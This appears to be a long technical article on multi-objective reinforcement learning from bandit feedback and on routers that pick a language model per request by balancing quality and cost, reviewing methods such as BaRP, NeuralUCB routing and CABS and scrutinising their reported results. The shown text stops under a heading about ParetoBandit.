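# Multi-objective reinforcement learning from bandit feedback and policies that adapt to stated preferences

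## What bandit feedback reveals when there are several objectives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its choices to receive more. The bandit problem is its simplest case. A learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Bandit feedback means that the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes one drug finds out how the patient did on that drug, but not how the same patient would have done on another.

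A textbook bandit returns a single number as its reward, but real decisions usually involve several objectives. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir whose operators want electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, and cannot get the best of all three at once. Engineers commonly combine the objectives into one reward before learning begins, look at the resulting behaviour, and change the weights if it is unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this leaves the trade-off to an engineer's guesses, which are hard to make well. For example, doubling the weight on power output need not double the power. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate score for each objective, so that the person affected by the outcome can decide later how to weigh them.

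### Contexts, vector rewards and preferences

A learner usually knows something about each case before it chooses. In a contextual bandit, each round begins with a context, such as a patient's history and symptoms. The learner then picks an arm and observes that arm's reward. For a problem with only a few possible contexts, the textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) suggests, as a first attempt, that the learner could run a separate bandit algorithm for each. With many contexts, the learner has to apply what it learns in one context to similar ones. A service that sends each question to one of several language models also faces a contextual bandit problem, with the question as the context and the models as the arms.

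When there are several objectives, the reward is a vector with one number per objective. In *Multi-objective Contextual Bandit Problem with Similarity Information* (2018), for instance, each arm has an average score on each objective that depends on the context, and the learner observes these averages with added noise. By convention, higher numbers are better throughout, so costs appear as savings or with a minus sign.

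A preference vector describes the user with non-negative weights that sum to one. The usual way to apply it is to multiply each objective's score by its weight and add the results. An answer that scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on cheapness is worth 0.7 to a user with weights (0.75, 0.25) and 0.5 to a user with the weights reversed. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) motivates this with a restaurant recommender. An excellent but expensive restaurant suits one diner but not another who wants a cheap meal, and more data about the restaurant won't change that. A preference-aware policy takes the preference vector as an input alongside the context and changes its choices accordingly.

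Whatever the user wants, the learner can only find out what the arms are like by pulling them. Pulling a poor arm loses reward, and regret is the standard measure of the total lost compared with choosing the best arm in every round. To keep regret low, many algorithms compute confidence bounds, an upper and a lower limit on each arm's plausible reward given the data so far, and try an arm as long as its upper bound is high enough that it might be the best. *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (Guan and Xu, 2026) places the bounds √(2 log T / N) above and below the observed average, where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. With 10,000 rounds, that distance is about 0.43 after 100 pulls and 0.11 after 1,600, so sixteen times as many pulls make the interval four times narrower.

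### Three kinds of feedback

How much the learner learns from pulling an arm depends on the feedback it receives. For example, suppose three arms have rewards on two objectives of A (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1), and the learner has just chosen A for a user with weights (0.7, 0.3).

In the most informative case, the learner sees the chosen arm's whole reward vector, here (1, 0), but learns nothing about the other arms. Guan and Xu use this model. From this vector, the learner can work out what A is worth to any user, including new ones. Each pull also improves the estimates for all objectives at once, so adding objectives does not by itself require more pulls.

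Often the learner sees only one overall score, in this case 0.7. That is enough to serve this user well but almost useless for the next one, because a 0.7 might come from an arm that is strong on one objective and a user who cares mostly about that objective, or from an arm that scores 0.7 on everything. The learner can infer more if it sees both the overall score and a score for each objective. Cao and colleagues point to hotel surveys, in which guests rate price, location and amenities separately and then give an overall rating, so one can infer a guest's weights from how the overall rating relates to the separate ones. Some arms help more than others with this inference. A rating of 0.7 for A shows that the first weight is 0.7, but B is worth 0.4 under every weighting, so a rating of B reveals nothing about the weights.

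The third possibility is a comparison, in which the learner shows two outcomes and the user says which is better. Our user prefers A to B, since 0.7 exceeds 0.4, but the answer is a single bit and leaves out the size of the gap. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) considers both numerical scores, which it treats as absolute feedback, and comparisons, or duels, which it treats as relative feedback. In its model, each pair of arms has its own probability that the first wins. A comparison can also be a vector. In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), the learner picks two arms and receives one binary answer from each of D users. One could equally ask a single person D questions, one for each objective. If that person is instead asked only "which is better overall?", they have to weigh the objectives against each other, and their answer does not show how they did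 so.

Language model training relies heavily on comparisons because people find them easier to give than consistent numerical scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a three-step method used for early models related to ChatGPT. Developers first trained a language model to follow instructions, then trained a reward model on pairs of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and finally tuned the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

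The Bradley-Terry model is used to get scores from pairs. It sets the probability that response a beats response b at σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded pairs, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives as the default loss for reward models. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the model puts the winner ahead by 2, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 2.13 if it puts the winner behind by 2, so training mostly corrects the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Because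 only differences matter, the scores have no fixed zero, and adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The same book advises treating the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems right, since a person who compares two answers on accuracy today and on brevity tomorrow has no single r for the model to learn.

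### One step or many

In a bandit, the choice made in one round has no effect on the context of the next. Treating one patient, for example, doesn't affect which patient arrives next. In sequential reinforcement learning, an action affects the situations that follow, called states, so the learner tries to steer them as well as respond to them. A robot that turns left, for example, next faces whatever is on the left. A bandit is the special case in which every episode has length one.

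This difference matters particularly when there are several objectives. Nearly all sequential methods rely on the Bellman equation, which values a decision as its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The equation still holds with a linear weighting, but Hayes and colleagues explain that it fails with a non-linear rule, because the worth of the total reward is no longer the sum of the worths of its parts. Suppose a user wants both objectives to reach 1 by the end of a two-step task. If the first step yielded (1, 0), the best second step yields (0, 1), and if the first yielded (0, 1), the best second step yields (1, 0), even when the state is the same in both cases. The policy therefore needs a memory of the rewards already received. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes the same dependence on history. In a one-step problem there are no earlier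 rewards, so the designer can use a non-linear rule without needing this memory.

It is less clear which side of this line a language model falls on. A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, which looks sequential. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual training set-up nonetheless reduces to a contextual bandit: the prompt is the context, the whole response is one large action, and a single reward arrives when the response is complete. The argument concerns problems with a checkable answer, where the reward is 1 or 0. It also holds for vector rewards as long as all the scores come at the end, but it would fail for an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again.

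### An arm that no weighting selects

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. Arms A (1, 0), B (0.4, 0.4) and C (0, 1) all lie on it, because in any pair each arm beats the other on one objective.

Choosing among them requires a scalarization, a rule that turns a vector into a number. Under the linear rule with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B always scores 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so a system that offers only linear weights will never choose B, the balanced option, for any user, even though no other option dominates it.

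The Tchebycheff rule starts from a fixed ideal point, here (1, 1). It measures how far each arm falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and selects the arm whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. A falls short by 0 and 0.5, C by 0.5 and 0, and B by 0.3 on both, so with equal weights the rule selects B. It also selects B for any other first weight between 0.375 and 0.625. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if the policy must be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same state, linear weights can miss parts of the Pareto front, but the Tchebycheff rule can reach all of it.

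Although B is on the front, randomizing between A and C dominates it. If the learner tosses a fair coin each round and pulls A on heads and C on tails, its long-run average reward is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than B's.

| Choice | Average outcome | Linear score, equal weights | Tchebycheff shortfall of the average | Average shortfall, round by round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
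| B | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip between A and C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Once a policy may randomize, it can also achieve any average on the straight lines between the arms, so the set of achievable averages becomes convex. Linear weights can then reach every point on the set's outer edge, and Qiu and colleagues show that the linear rule recovers the entire front. In practice, it is enough to find a convex coverage set, a collection of deterministic policies that contains a best one for every linear weighting, and to mix those policies at random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* proves that no policy dominates such a mixture. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods, under various names, amount to linear scalarization, and convexity is a large part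 of why this works.

All of this holds if the user cares about the average outcome. The last two columns of the table give the coin flip different values. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of the individual outcomes, and ask which one matters to the user. A commuter whose employer is relaxed about starting times can let early days make up for late ones, but one who is fined for every late arrival cannot. A patient who takes only one course of treatment has no other outcomes to average it with. For such users the coin flip is a bad choice because every outcome is lopsided, and B is the best option. With linear weights the two utilities are equal, so a linear score cannot reflect the difference.

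Linear weights also make it hard for users to control the balance between objectives. Along the line from A to C, a user with w = 0.49 gets C every time and a user with w = 0.51 gets A every time. At exactly 0.5, all the mixtures tie and the rule doesn't determine which to use. Qiu and colleagues show that Tchebycheff weights can pick out each point on such a flat stretch. In this example, the best mixture for weight w pulls A a fraction w of the time, so a small change in the weight slightly changes the balance. This matters to anyone who wants to adjust the balance gradually, even if they care only about averages.

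Dominance also gives a definition of regret that needs no weights. The Pareto gap of an arm is the smallest amount that must be added to all its scores so that no other arm dominates it, and Pareto regret is the sum of the gaps of the arms the learner pulled. Every arm on the front has gap zero, but some arms off it do too. Guan and Xu observe that an arm worth (1, 0) has gap zero next to an arm worth (1, 1), because any addition, however small, puts it ahead on the first objective.

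Pareto regret is a lenient standard. A learner that always pulls A has none, yet a user with weights (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.1 a round from A and would have got 0.9 from C. This leniency explains Guan and Xu's answer to the question in their title. A learner can stop incurring Pareto regret by finding the best arm on one objective, whichever shows the clearest winner, provided that the best arms on single objectives are themselves Pareto optimal. The resulting bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and does not depend on the number of objectives. Mapping the whole front is a different and harder task. *The Role of Coordinates in Pareto Regret for Adversarial Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) states that, when an adversary may choose the rewards, zero Pareto regret guarantees only that no single fixed arm would have done strictly better on every objective. A learner that always pulls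 B meets this condition, even though the coin flip does better on both objectives.

### Scoring a whole set of trade-offs

A system that serves many preferences produces many outcomes. The most common way to summarize them in one number is the hypervolume, the area or volume that the outcomes dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. For example, with two objectives and the origin as reference, the points (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) each dominate the rectangle between themselves and the origin. The hypervolume is the total area the three rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. From 0 to 0.2 on the first axis, the tallest rectangle reaches 0.9, for an area of 0.18. From 0.2 to 0.5 it reaches 0.5, which adds 0.15, and from 0.5 to 0.9 it reaches 0.2, which adds 0.08. The total is 0.41.

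The choice of reference point can change the hypervolume considerably. Measured from the origin, arms A and C have no area, since each scores zero on one objective, so B accounts for the three-arm set's entire hypervolume of 0.16. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a study of language-model training, avoids this by placing the reference point a tenth of the observed range below the worst score on each objective. For the three arms, that point is (−0.1, −0.1), from which A and C also contribute and the hypervolume is 0.37. Hypervolumes from two papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same reference point and scales.

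Hypervolume does not measure who received which outcome. Researchers measure that with the mean inner product, (1/N) Σ wᵢ·rᵢ, which is the weighted sum of the rewards the system obtained under each test preference, averaged over the preferences. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026), two methods for steering a language model's output as it writes, both report it beside the hypervolume. If users with weights (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) receive the three points above in that order, the mean inner product is 0.67. Swapping the first and last users' outcomes lowers it to 0.39, while the hypervolume stays at 0.41.

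One measure can also rise while the other falls. The middle user's inner product is 0.5 with (0.5, 0.5) but would be 0.55 with (0.9, 0.2), the first user's outcome. If the system makes that switch, the mean inner product rises to 0.69 and the hypervolume falls to 0.32. This happens because the inner product is a linear score and (0.5, 0.5) lies below the line between its neighbours, which is also why B could never win. Reporting only the inner product therefore amounts to assuming that users have linear preferences.

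### Where the single policy came from

Until the late 2010s, a designer who did not know the user's weights in advance usually either trained one policy for an average user or trained and stored a separate policy for each of many weightings. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one neural network over the whole space of linear preferences. The network takes the state and the preference vector as inputs and predicts, for each action, the total future reward on every objective. They credit Abels and colleagues with a single network of the same kind.

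They improved the earlier update. When their algorithm estimates the future value for one preference, it also considers the network's predictions under other sampled preferences and keeps whichever scores highest under the current preference's weights, so a good strategy found for one user is immediately available to another. On a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, this roughly doubled the average utility, from 163 to 321, though results varied widely between runs. In a restaurant-booking dialogue task, the gain was smaller, from 2.38 to 2.65.

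Yang and colleagues also tried to recover a hidden preference from overall scores alone. They kept the trained policy fixed and searched for the weights that gave it the highest score. In a navigation task where the hidden preference was for protein alone, this method gave protein a weight of 0.96 after 15 episodes. It did worse in Mario. They considered the inferred weights well aligned with the true ones, but in two of the five game variants the wrong objective had the largest weight after 100 episodes.

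A year later, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, studied the case where no preference is available during learning. Their agent first explores an unknown environment without any weights, then must compute a near-optimal policy for whatever weights a customer names. They proved that on the order of min(d, S)·H³SA/ε² trial runs are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of objectives, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of a run and ε the tolerated error. Halving the tolerated error quadruples this bound, and adding objectives raises it only until there are as many objectives as states.

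Their agent was given the reward vectors from the start and had to learn only how actions lead from state to state. This was a large advantage over a bandit learner, which has no transitions to learn but doesn't know the rewards. Qiu and colleagues later removed this advantage. Their agent also estimates the rewards during exploration, and can then plan for any number of preferences under the Tchebycheff rule without collecting more data.

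## Choosing a language model for each request with one adjustable router

A company that runs an AI assistant can usually choose among several language models, some of which cost many times more per request than others. The expensive models answer more questions correctly, but many requests are easy enough for a cheap one. A router is a program that reads each request and picks the model to answer it, which makes it a contextual bandit learner with two objectives, quality and cost.

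Researchers compare routers using logs in which every model has answered every question. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provides one with 405,467 outcomes from 11 models, each with a quality score and a price in dollars. The questions come mostly from existing tests of mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and programming. Hu and colleagues also calculated the choices of an oracle that knows all the outcomes in advance and always picks the cheapest of the best-scoring models. The oracle seldom chose GPT-4, the strongest model in the log, because a cheaper model usually scored just as well. It often chose one of two small models that answer only about half of all questions correctly.

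Real routers fell far short of that. Hu and colleagues built two that estimate each model's score on a new request, one from the most similar past requests and one with a small neural network. They compared both with a router that ignores the request and picks models at random, in whatever proportions give the best average quality for the money, like the coin flip between arms A and C. Both of the routers they built matched the best single models at similar or lower cost, but neither clearly beat the random mix.

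These routers also had the benefit of the complete log, whereas a router in service gets only bandit feedback.

### How BaRP turns a preference into a choice

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BaRP, a router that trains on bandit feedback and takes the user's preference vector as an input. According to the paper, earlier routers had at most one of these features. GraphRouter, which represents requests, tasks and models as a graph, needs every model's result on each training request and offers only three preset balances of quality and cost. RouterDC, which learns to match requests with the models that answer them well, needs the same complete data and fixes the balance during training. LLM Bandit accepts a preference but needs complete data for its initial training.

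BaRP's reward for a request is

r = w_q · q − w_c · min(c/τ, 1).

Here q is the answer's score between 0 and 1, c is its cost, and w_q and w_c are the user's weights on quality and cost, which sum to one. Dividing by τ puts the cost on the same scale as the score, and the cap makes all costs above τ count the same.

Suppose a strong model would score 0.9 on a request at a scaled cost of 0.8, and a cheap one would score 0.7 at a cost of 0.1. If a user puts weight w_c on cost and 1 − w_c on score, the strong model is worth 0.9 − 1.7w_c and the cheap one 0.7 − 0.8w_c. The two are equal when w_c is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The router should choose the strong model when w_c is below that and the cheap one when it is above.

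The switching point depends on the request. On a harder request, where the cheap model would score only 0.2, the strong model is better up to a cost weight of 0.5. If both models answer an easy request equally well, the cheap model is better at any positive cost weight. As a user raises the cost weight, the router therefore moves requests to the cheap model a few at a time, starting with the easy ones, and average quality and cost change gradually. With only one context, linear weights would cause a sudden jump from one arm to the other.

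However, users need to know τ to convert weights into dollars, because at equal weights BaRP treats τ dollars as worth a full point of score. Wei and colleagues list the learning rate, batch size and entropy coefficient among their settings, but not τ. Weights also don't cap the monthly bill, so users who want a cap need a spending limit. And users still have to know which weights match their preferences.

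The router is small. Its prompt encoder, a pretrained network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 whose parameters stay fixed, turns the request into 384 numbers. A preference encoder, which BaRP trains, turns the two weights into a longer list of numbers. A two-layer network called the decision head takes the two lists joined together and computes one score per model. The softmax function converts these scores o into probabilities, giving model a the probability e^(o_a) / Σ_k e^(o_k), where the sum runs over all the models. BaRP draws a model at random with these probabilities during training, so that it keeps trying alternatives, and picks the most probable model when in use.

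### Learning from one outcome at a time

For each training request, BaRP draws a cost weight at random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, so that the policy gets practice at every balance. It then draws a model, looks up that model's score and cost, and computes the reward. The update rule is REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a choice more probable if its reward was above a baseline and less probable if it was below. BaRP's baseline b is the average reward in the current batch of 32 requests. The loss for one request is

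−(r − b) · log π(a) − β · H(π),

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen model. H(π) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when all the models are equally likely. The entropy bonus, with β = 0.05, discourages the policy from settling on one model before it has tried the others.

Suppose that the policy so far picks the strong and cheap models half the time each, whatever the weights. For a user with equal weights, the cheap model earns a reward of 0.3 and the strong model earns 0.05, so the average is 0.175. If the policy draws the cheap model, the update makes that model more probable because its reward is above the average. If it draws the strong model, the update makes the strong model less probable, which also raises the probability of the cheap one.

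The baseline works less well for users with extreme preferences. For a user who ignores cost, the reward is 0.9 from the strong model and 0.7 from the cheap one. Both are far above the baseline of 0.175, so each update reinforces whichever model the policy drew. The policy still learns to favor the strong model in the long run, because the strong model's reward exceeds the baseline by 0.725 and the cheap model's by only 0.525, but the learning is noisier than necessary. A baseline that depended on the preference would remove much of this noise.

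### What one outcome reveals about other preferences

Each call yields more information than BaRP uses. Suppose the router calls the strong model for a user with equal weights and receives a score of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8. It computes a reward of 0.05 and updates the policy for that preference. But the score and cost make up the strong model's whole reward vector, so they also determine its reward on this request under every other preference. The reward would be 0.73 at a cost weight of 0.1, for example, and −0.46 at 0.8. Only the rewards of the models that weren't called remain unknown.

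Under another preference, the policy might have drawn the strong model much more or less often, so an update that reuses an outcome for that preference has to multiply by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the policy drew the strong model with probability 0.1 but would have drawn it with probability 0.8 under the other preference, the outcome counts eight times. A few such outcomes can outweigh the rest, so reuse works best between similar preferences.

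A simpler option is to predict scores and costs instead of choices. Hu and colleagues' routers estimate each model's score, multiply it by the user's willingness to pay, λ, and subtract the cost. As long as no cost reaches the cap, this ranks the models exactly as BaRP's reward does with λ = τ · w_q / w_c. Every outcome improves predictions that are used for all users, and if a provider changes its prices, the operator can enter the new ones. The same method could learn from bandit feedback if the router tried each model often enough on each kind of request. But its predictions have to be accurate for every model, whereas BaRP only needs to rank the right model first.

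Wei and colleagues did not test this kind of bandit router. They compared BaRP with classical bandit algorithms, but those predict the combined reward and so leave the same information unused.

### Results on familiar and unseen tasks

Wei and colleagues trained BaRP on four sets of questions from RouterBench and on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. They tested it on held-out questions from those five sets and on three new sets, two from RouterBench and one called HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On the original five sets, BaRP averaged 73.57%, compared with 70.87% for always calling the largest model and 65.42% for GraphRouter. On the new sets, it averaged 66.08%, compared with 64.50% for the largest model and 52.45% for GraphRouter. Across all eight sets, BaRP cost $0.47 per thousand requests, half of GraphRouter's $0.94 and a seventh of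 the largest model's $3.29.

Wei and colleagues also varied the cost weight without retraining the router. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost by about 80%, but it also lowered scores, most noticeably on Natural Questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The preference input therefore shifts the router's choices in the intended direction. It is less clear that each setting gives the best quality available for its cost, because they report no hypervolume and no comparison with routers trained for a single weight.

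Splitting the averages by source shows where BaRP's lead comes from.

| Average score (%) | Four familiar RouterBench sets | Natural Questions | Two unseen RouterBench sets | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRP | 81.2 | 43.0 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| Largest model | 81.3 | 29.2 | 76.3 | 40.9 |
| GraphRouter | 71.9 | 31.6 | 67.6 | 22.2 |
| RouterDC | 71.8 | 31.0 | 54.3 | 25.0 |

On the RouterBench sets, BaRP only ties with the largest model, GPT-4. Its lead over the largest model comes entirely from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where the candidates are six different open models. The largest of those six may not be the best. Wei and colleagues report individual models' scores only for the RouterBench sets, so one of the other five might have matched BaRP on its own.

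The comparison with GraphRouter is also unreliable. GraphRouter's scores on the five familiar tasks average 63.82%, not the published 65.42%, which makes BaRP's lead slightly larger. But GraphRouter scored 46.83% on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, while always calling the smallest model scores 52.41%. GraphRouter probably hasn't learned that task properly, so it is a weak baseline.

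### Checking the costs and the simulation

BaRP's low cost is hard to reconcile with its scores when compared with a random mix of models. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives average prices for RouterBench. At those prices, a random mix of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that costs $0.47 per thousand requests can send only about 8% of them to GPT-4. It would score roughly 66% on the six RouterBench sets, where BaRP averages 79.5%. That would be a very large improvement, since earlier routers could barely match a random mix on the same log. Either BaRP almost always picks a cheaper model when one is good enough, or its scores and costs come from different settings. The main results are given without the preference weights used. A separate run with equal weights scored 74.32% on the familiar tasks, which doesn't match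 the headline figure either.

The sweep of the cost weight appears to report costs on a different scale from the main results. Its average costs fall from $0.074 to $0.015, but in the main results, always calling GPT-4, the largest model, costs $0.0033 per request. No mix of these models could cost twenty times as much as GPT-4, so only the proportional fall is informative.

Wei and colleagues also trained three classical bandit algorithms on the same inputs. LinUCB picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Linear Thompson sampling picks each arm with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the arm that looks best, but occasionally picks one at random. With equal weights, the three algorithms scored 61.7%, 64.3% and 65.6% respectively, compared with 74.3% for BaRP. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the algorithms' linear models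 and conclude that routing needs a non-linear policy. But BaRP still scored 73.96% with a linear decision head, which counts against their explanation.

The number of passes through the data may matter more. BaRP goes through the training log 100 times and draws a model afresh each time, so it can learn from several models' results on the same request. If the classical algorithms made a single pass, as they usually do, they had far less to learn from. A router in service would also get only one try at each request, so BaRP's training can give it more feedback per request than real bandit feedback would.

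The simulation is also easier than real use because every outcome in the log is graded, either by exact match with the right answer or by GPT-4, whereas real users rarely grade what they receive. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform where users vote on the answers that different routers obtain, gives an early indication of how much this matters. After 109 votes, some routers with strong offline designs had not done well with users, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

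The 11 RouterBench candidates are also old. They date from around 2023 and include Claude 2 and Llama 2. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routers, including GraphRouter and RouterDC but not BaRP, on 33 newer models. The leading methods performed almost equally well when choosing among small models, even though one mainly sorts requests into clusters and needs no neural-network training. With flagship models in the pool, the best routers gained up to 4% in accuracy over always calling GPT-5, or saved up to 31.7% of the cost at the same accuracy. Several others did worse than GPT-5 alone. Beating GraphRouter on models from around 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a router is worth using with newer ones.

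The one test of BaRP with a much larger pool is in *FlexRouter* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which let each router choose ten models per question and counted a success if any of the ten was right. With 3,811 candidates, BaRP succeeded 83.2% of the time, level with EmbedLLM, a router that scores each model separately. With 5,000 candidates and different tests, BaRP reached 91.4% and EmbedLLM 98.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, BaRP's ten choices included a right answer 79.8% of the time, while a single strong reference model scored 95.3%. This fits a general weakness of bandit feedback with thousands of arms, because the learner can try each arm on only a few requests. However, BaRP was not built to pick ten models per question.

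### Exploring where predictions are uncertain

BaRP explores by drawing models at random, so it can waste calls on models whose results it could already predict. Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, direct exploration towards the least certain choices instead. Their router trains a network to predict the reward μ of each pairing of a request with a model. It then adds an uncertainty bonus, so that the score of a pairing is

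μ + β√(gᵀA⁻¹g).

Here g is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, with a constant added, and the matrix A summarizes the g of every past choice. The bonus is large for pairings unlike those the router has tried and shrinks as it tries similar ones, so the score works as an upper confidence bound. A second output of the network estimates whether exploration is worthwhile on the current request. If it isn't, the router ignores the bonus and picks the model with the highest predicted reward.

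Tsai and Tran define the reward as q · e^(−λc), where c is a scaled cost and λ sets how much cost matters. With the strong and cheap models from before, the best choice switches at a λ of about 0.36. This reward differs most from BaRP's when the answer is wrong. Tsai and Tran's reward for a wrong answer is zero, whatever the answer cost. BaRP's reward with equal weights is −0.4 for a wrong answer from the strong model and −0.05 for one from the cheap model. When no available model can answer a question, therefore, only BaRP's reward favors the cheaper model.

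A user cannot adjust this router, because λ is a constant and not an input. Complete information over preferences still helps, because an operator who keeps the score and cost of each past call can recompute all the rewards for a new λ and retrain the network without making new calls.

Tsai and Tran replayed 36,497 RouterBench requests in 20 portions and retrained the network after each. Its average reward stayed around 0.59 to 0.61, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for always choosing the lowest cost and 0.31 to 0.33 for choosing at random. It spent about a third as much as a reference that always chooses the highest quality, but its quality was noticeably lower. An existing router, RouteLLM-BERT, had an average reward of only 0.35 to 0.36, but Tsai and Tran let it choose only between the models with the highest and lowest average rewards. They don't report the reward from always calling the model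 with the highest average reward, a baseline that several routers failed to beat in tests by Li and colleagues.

### Estimating what the other models would have scored

Even with better exploration, the router gets only one model's result per request. Sridhar and colleagues estimate some of the missing results. Language models often share training data and designs, so one model's result on a request helps predict how others would have done. Before the router goes into service, Sridhar and colleagues train a predictor on logs in which every model has answered each request. Then, each time the router calls a model and receives its score, the predictor estimates what some of the other models would have scored. These estimates, called surrogate rewards, serve as extra training data.

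The simpler of their two algorithms, CABS-C, pools surrogate rewards with real ones, after subtracting a running estimate of each model's average prediction error. With K models, T requests and rewards that are linear in d features, the regret bound for a standard contextual bandit algorithm grows as √(dKT), leaving out logarithmic factors. If each call also brings m surrogate rewards, the bound for CABS-C is

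√(dKT/(m+1)) + ε√(K²T/(m+1)),

where ε limits the random error in the surrogates. Three surrogates per call halve the first term, but the second can cancel the gain. With m = 3, the total is lower than the standard bound only if ε is below √(d/K), ignoring constants.

In the experiments d was 128, and RouterBench has 11 models, so this threshold is about 3.4. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, even poor surrogates would seem good enough. But CABS-C had higher regret than LinUCB on RouterBench when cost mattered moderately or a lot. One likely reason is that the bound assumes a constant average error for each model, whereas Sridhar and colleagues found that the error depends partly on the request.

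Their second algorithm, CABS-D, protects against this. It runs CABS-C alongside a standard bandit algorithm that ignores the surrogates, and shifts weight towards whichever appears to be losing less. Its regret bound is the smaller of those two algorithms' bounds, up to logarithmic factors. Sridhar and colleagues tested this protection by adding noise to the surrogates and biasing them against the best models. With little weight on cost, the heaviest corruption raised CABS-D's average regret on RouterBench from 0.214 to 0.246, still below LinUCB's 0.261.

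Sridhar and colleagues retested BaRP in the same experiments. Each method tried to maximize the score minus ρ times the cost in dollars, with the result limited to between 0 and 1, for values of ρ from 0 to 1,000. Most of these values penalize cost heavily. At ρ = 300, which Sridhar and colleagues still count as low, GPT-4's average cost of $0.0032 lowers the value of its answer by 0.97. They ran everything with two text encoders, mDeBERTa and the MiniLM encoder that BaRP uses.

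| Average utility on RouterBench | mDeBERTa: low ρ | medium ρ | high ρ | MiniLM: low ρ | medium ρ | high ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Thompson sampling | 0.651 | 0.573 | 0.538 | 0.628 | 0.499 | 0.365 |
| BaRP | 0.635 | 0.568 | 0.425 | 0.633 | 0.528 | 0.400 |
| CABS-D, linear | 0.675 | 0.582 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.527 | 0.398 |
| LinUCB shown every model's result | 0.684 | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.670 | 0.541 | 0.424 |

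In all three ranges, BaRP does worse than linear Thompson sampling with the mDeBERTa encoder and better with MiniLM. Sridhar and colleagues had to adapt BaRP to their definition of utility, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, which method does better depends on the encoder, and BaRP's ten-point lead over Thompson sampling in the original experiments looks like a result of that particular set-up.

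With mDeBERTa, CABS-D does best among the bandit methods, and at low ρ it closes about 85% of the gap between ordinary LinUCB and a version that sees every model's result. With MiniLM, it is clearly ahead of BaRP only at low ρ. CABS-D also needs complete logs to train its predictor, the requirement that Wei and colleagues set out to remove, so an operator who starts with only live traffic cannot use it.

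CABS-D also lacks BaRP's adjustability. Its input describes the request but not the user's preference, so each trained router works for only one value of ρ. However, the predictor behind it estimates scores and costs separately, so the same predictor can supply surrogate rewards for any ρ.

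## Routing under a spending limit while prices and models change

An operator using BaRP on a fixed budget would have to find a suitable cost weight by trial and error, and search again whenever a provider changed its prices or requests became harder. ParetoBandit, a router that Taberner-Miller released in April 2026, lets the operator set an average cost per request in dollars and adjusts the weight automatically.

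*Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints*, by Panda, Magazine and colleagues, presents PILOT, an earlier bandit router that divides a total budget over a known set of requests. ParetoBandit doesn't need to know how many requests will come.

### How ParetoBandit chooses a model

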